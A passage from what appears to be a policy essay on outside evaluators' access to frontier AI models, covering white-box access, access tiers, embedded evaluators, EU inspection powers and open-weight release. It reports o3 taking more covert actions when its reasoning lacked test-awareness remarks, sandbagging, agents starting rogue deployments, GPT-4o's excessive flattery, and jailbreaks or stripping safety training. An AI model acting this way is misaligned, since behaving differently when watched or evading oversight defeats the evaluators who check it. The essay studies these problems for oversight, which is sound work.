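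The argument is sound in principle but hard to use. A capable model will almost certainly represent what the user has just said, whether or not it panders to them, so finding that representation doesn't show pandering. If a probe finds nothing, it may have learned the wrong direction, as happened with the deception probe that missed sandbagging. Two benefits on Casper and colleagues' list are more practical. Gradients speed up the search for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

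Since then, the main argument for white-box access has become that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that test awareness is always present and affects the results of any black-box evaluation. Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

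This is good evidence that o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. It also shows that "deeper access" can be quite modest, since the researchers needed to rewrite the model's reasoning, which ordinary interfaces don't allow, but did not need activations. They would need activations for a model that recognises a test without writing this down. Apollo cites the steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what evaluators could do with that access.

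Apollo asks companies to give evaluators the model's raw written reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let outsiders suppress the model's awareness of being tested if the company does so in its own tests. Apollo calls this white-box access, but companies could provide all of it without handing over the weights.

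Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies and would benefit from these changes, but its demand for parity between internal and external evaluators is easy to defend. If a company says that suppressing test awareness made little difference to its model, an outsider who cannot steer the model cannot check the claim.

### Reasons for caution

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but list several ways they could happen. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Leaked records of how someone got past the safeguards would help other attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry technical knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be more likely to spread such knowledge, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

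A company might accept these risks if internal access greatly improved audits. So far, the measured improvement has been modest, except in special cases such as comparing a narrowly fine-tuned model with its earlier version.

Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. Some reports could draw on notes about the passage, and others on the output of interpretability tools that had processed the same passage in Gemma 2 2B. A third group received tool output from the wrong passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

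| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Interpretability tools | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |

The 60 reports written with the wrong tool output still contained 9.65 citations on average. Of these, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, meaning their conclusions were roughly right but they cited irrelevant material. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

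Yoo's task was to interpret a policy text, and a model's activations are not much use for that. The auditor was also a 7-billion-parameter model, and a better one might have noticed the mismatch. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether activations help to audit a model. It does suggest that a regulator should not be impressed by the number of SAE features in a report, and that swapping in evidence from another case is a good test of an automated auditor.

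For some questions, documents and staff are more useful than activations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The answer depends heavily on how well each company monitors its agents, and recordings of activations would not show that.

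The right kind of access also depends on how much time evaluators have. External evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They point out that deeper access usually takes longer to use, so a team might learn more from a month with the model's written reasoning than from a week with its activations.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

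| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers; raw written reasoning; versions without safety training; the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; details of safeguards; statements about the company's own tests | Detailed descriptions of those tests; settings used in deployment | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts |
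| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

For interpretability, the important distinction is between AL2 and AL3. At AL2, an evaluator could apply LIME to the output probabilities or fine-tune the model to look for sandbagging, but could not train probes. Charnock and colleagues think companies could easily provide AL2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

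They matched the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In their reading, AL1 is current best practice, AL2 is the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations.

Brundage and colleagues use a confusingly similar label, AAL, for their four AI Assurance Levels. These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, rather than which tools the auditor received. Brundage and colleagues say the highest level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

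### Remote, on-site and embedded access

A developer can provide the same level of access in different ways, and the choice affects who can use it and who controls the results.

| Route | Where the weights are | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | On anyone's machine | Exploratory work and replication | Nobody can reverse it |
| Remote execution | On a host's servers | Experiments that fit the host's tools | The host sees the tests and can withdraw access |
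| On-site work | On the developer's premises | Full internal access for a few people | Costly, and hard for others to repeat |
| Embedded evaluators | On the developer's systems | Questions about training, safeguards and company practice | The developer chooses the evaluator and sets the terms |
| Legal powers | Wherever the regulator's decision requires | Developers that refuse to cooperate | The regulator needs the skills and computers to use the access |

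On-site work has precedents in other industries. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors in a secure room at the developer's offices could use the weights directly to investigate their questions, including those that arise during the audit.

Embedded evaluators go further, since they work inside the company for months and can talk to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

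Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and much broader access.

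These descriptions do not make clear whether METR can record activations or use gradients. The restriction on architecture would make this awkward, because a single activation reveals the width of the residual stream and a full set reveals the number of layers. Anthropic could avoid this by giving METR tools that return only a probe's score or a written description. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the restriction differently, as a list of things Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. If that version is right, METR may be able to see the architecture as long as it doesn't publish it.

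OpenAI's plans are clearer about model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model, but access to one may only mean being able to query it. Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If this goes ahead, an outside team will be using interpretability tools on a closed model.

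Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

Evaluators also need to be able to report the problems they find. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Under the later agreements, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information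 but not merely unfavourable findings. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Money and working relationships can also influence a report. Anthropic pays Faculty, the Accenture business it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR acknowledged in its risk report that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Deeper technical access would not solve either problem.

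### What the European Commission can demand

A regulator does not have to wait for an invitation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, explains what this access can include. Article 2 lists:

- access through an interface;
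- "internal access", which the article does not define further;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, which would presumably cover recording activations and steering.

The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's activity if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The company would then no longer see the tests, which removes one of the main drawbacks of hosted access.

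The Commission can only request access that is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so it would need a reason to ask for weights when an interface would do. Each decision has to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and a deadline. The regulation does not require the weights to leave the company's servers, and the Commission may prefer that they stay there, because a government copy would be another target for thieves and running a very large model takes a lot of hardware.

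The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard, but it may count against the people with the most experience, such as evaluators who already work for these companies.

Article 2 describes a power to inspect but doesn't show that any inspections have taken place. Anyone citing it as a working route to weights should first check whether the Commission has issued a decision under it.

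### Publishing the weights

Public release gives researchers the most freedom, and CSET's data show some of what they do with it. Miller and colleagues looked at papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights (242 after removing duplicates). About 67% of the papers involved fine-tuning a model, 27% compressing one to make it cheaper to run, and 27% examining a model's internals. In one case, researchers in Singapore identified layers critical for safety and edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

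By contrast, all 129 papers in the sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so the 27% is not the share of all open-model research that looks at internals. The contrast with closed models partly reflects what companies allowed at the time. If Anthropic had sold access to activations in 2024, some of the Claude papers would probably have used it. The data show that researchers use internal access when they have it, but not how much of this work improved safety.

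Weights alone also leave some questions unanswered. If a model solves a benchmark problem, its activations may not show whether it had seen a similar problem in training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study of this question, which was possible because Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. The researchers showed that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions in training data can make progress look greater than it is. Ai2 is promoting its own approach, but most open-weight models do have this limitation. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with public pretraining data.

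The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because people would still have their copies.

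Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filters and remove its safety training by fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of text models. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Thinking Machines tried to measure the added risk before releasing its open-weight model, Inkling. It fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests and tested it on dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other fields. This version was about as capable as existing open-weight models, so Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling would add little risk. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses. But if every developer compares its model with those already available, each release raises the baseline for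 the next, and many small increases in risk could add up. Thinking Machines says such a comparison is not sufficient.

A model does not have to be the most capable for its release to help interpretability research. Researchers can develop and test most methods on models that are already public. The strongest reason to study a frontier model is that it may behave in new ways, and its developer can let researchers study it through hosted or on-site access without giving everyone a permanent copy. Release is easier to justify for a model that adds little to what attackers can already download, especially if the developer also publishes the training data.

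### From open models to closed ones

The case for relying on open models depends on how far findings from them apply to closed ones, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from an open model. Researchers had used its gradients to design the attacks, then found that they also worked on the closed models. So models from different companies can fail on the same inputs, but this doesn't show that they work the same way inside.

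Methods probably carry over from open to closed models better than particular results do. Probes work on both, but a probe trained on Llama would be useless on Claude because the numbers in the two models' activations have different meanings. The developer has to collect new activations, train a new probe and choose a new threshold. The developer also has to retest claims such as "deception is easiest to detect in the middle layers", particularly since the best layer was hard to identify even within a single family of open models.

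Some results from open-weight models are less likely to transfer to closed models because the two differ in size and training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A behaviour that first appears in a frontier model may therefore be missing from every model that outsiders can download. Developers of closed models also keep much of their training secret, so an outsider can't easily judge which open model is the closest match.

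For the developer of a closed model, a tool's failures on an open model are more informative than its successes. If a lie detector for Gemma fails when the model writes like a pirate, the developer has a good reason to run the same test. Even if the detector works on Gemma, the developer still has to find out whether it works on the closed model.

An outside team could use an open model in place of the mock version that Casper and colleagues describe. It would write its code on the open model, decide in advance what would count as a finding, and ask the developer of a closed model to run the code unchanged. If the team published both sets of results, including the failures, other researchers would learn which findings also hold for the closed model, and the developer would not have to release its weights.
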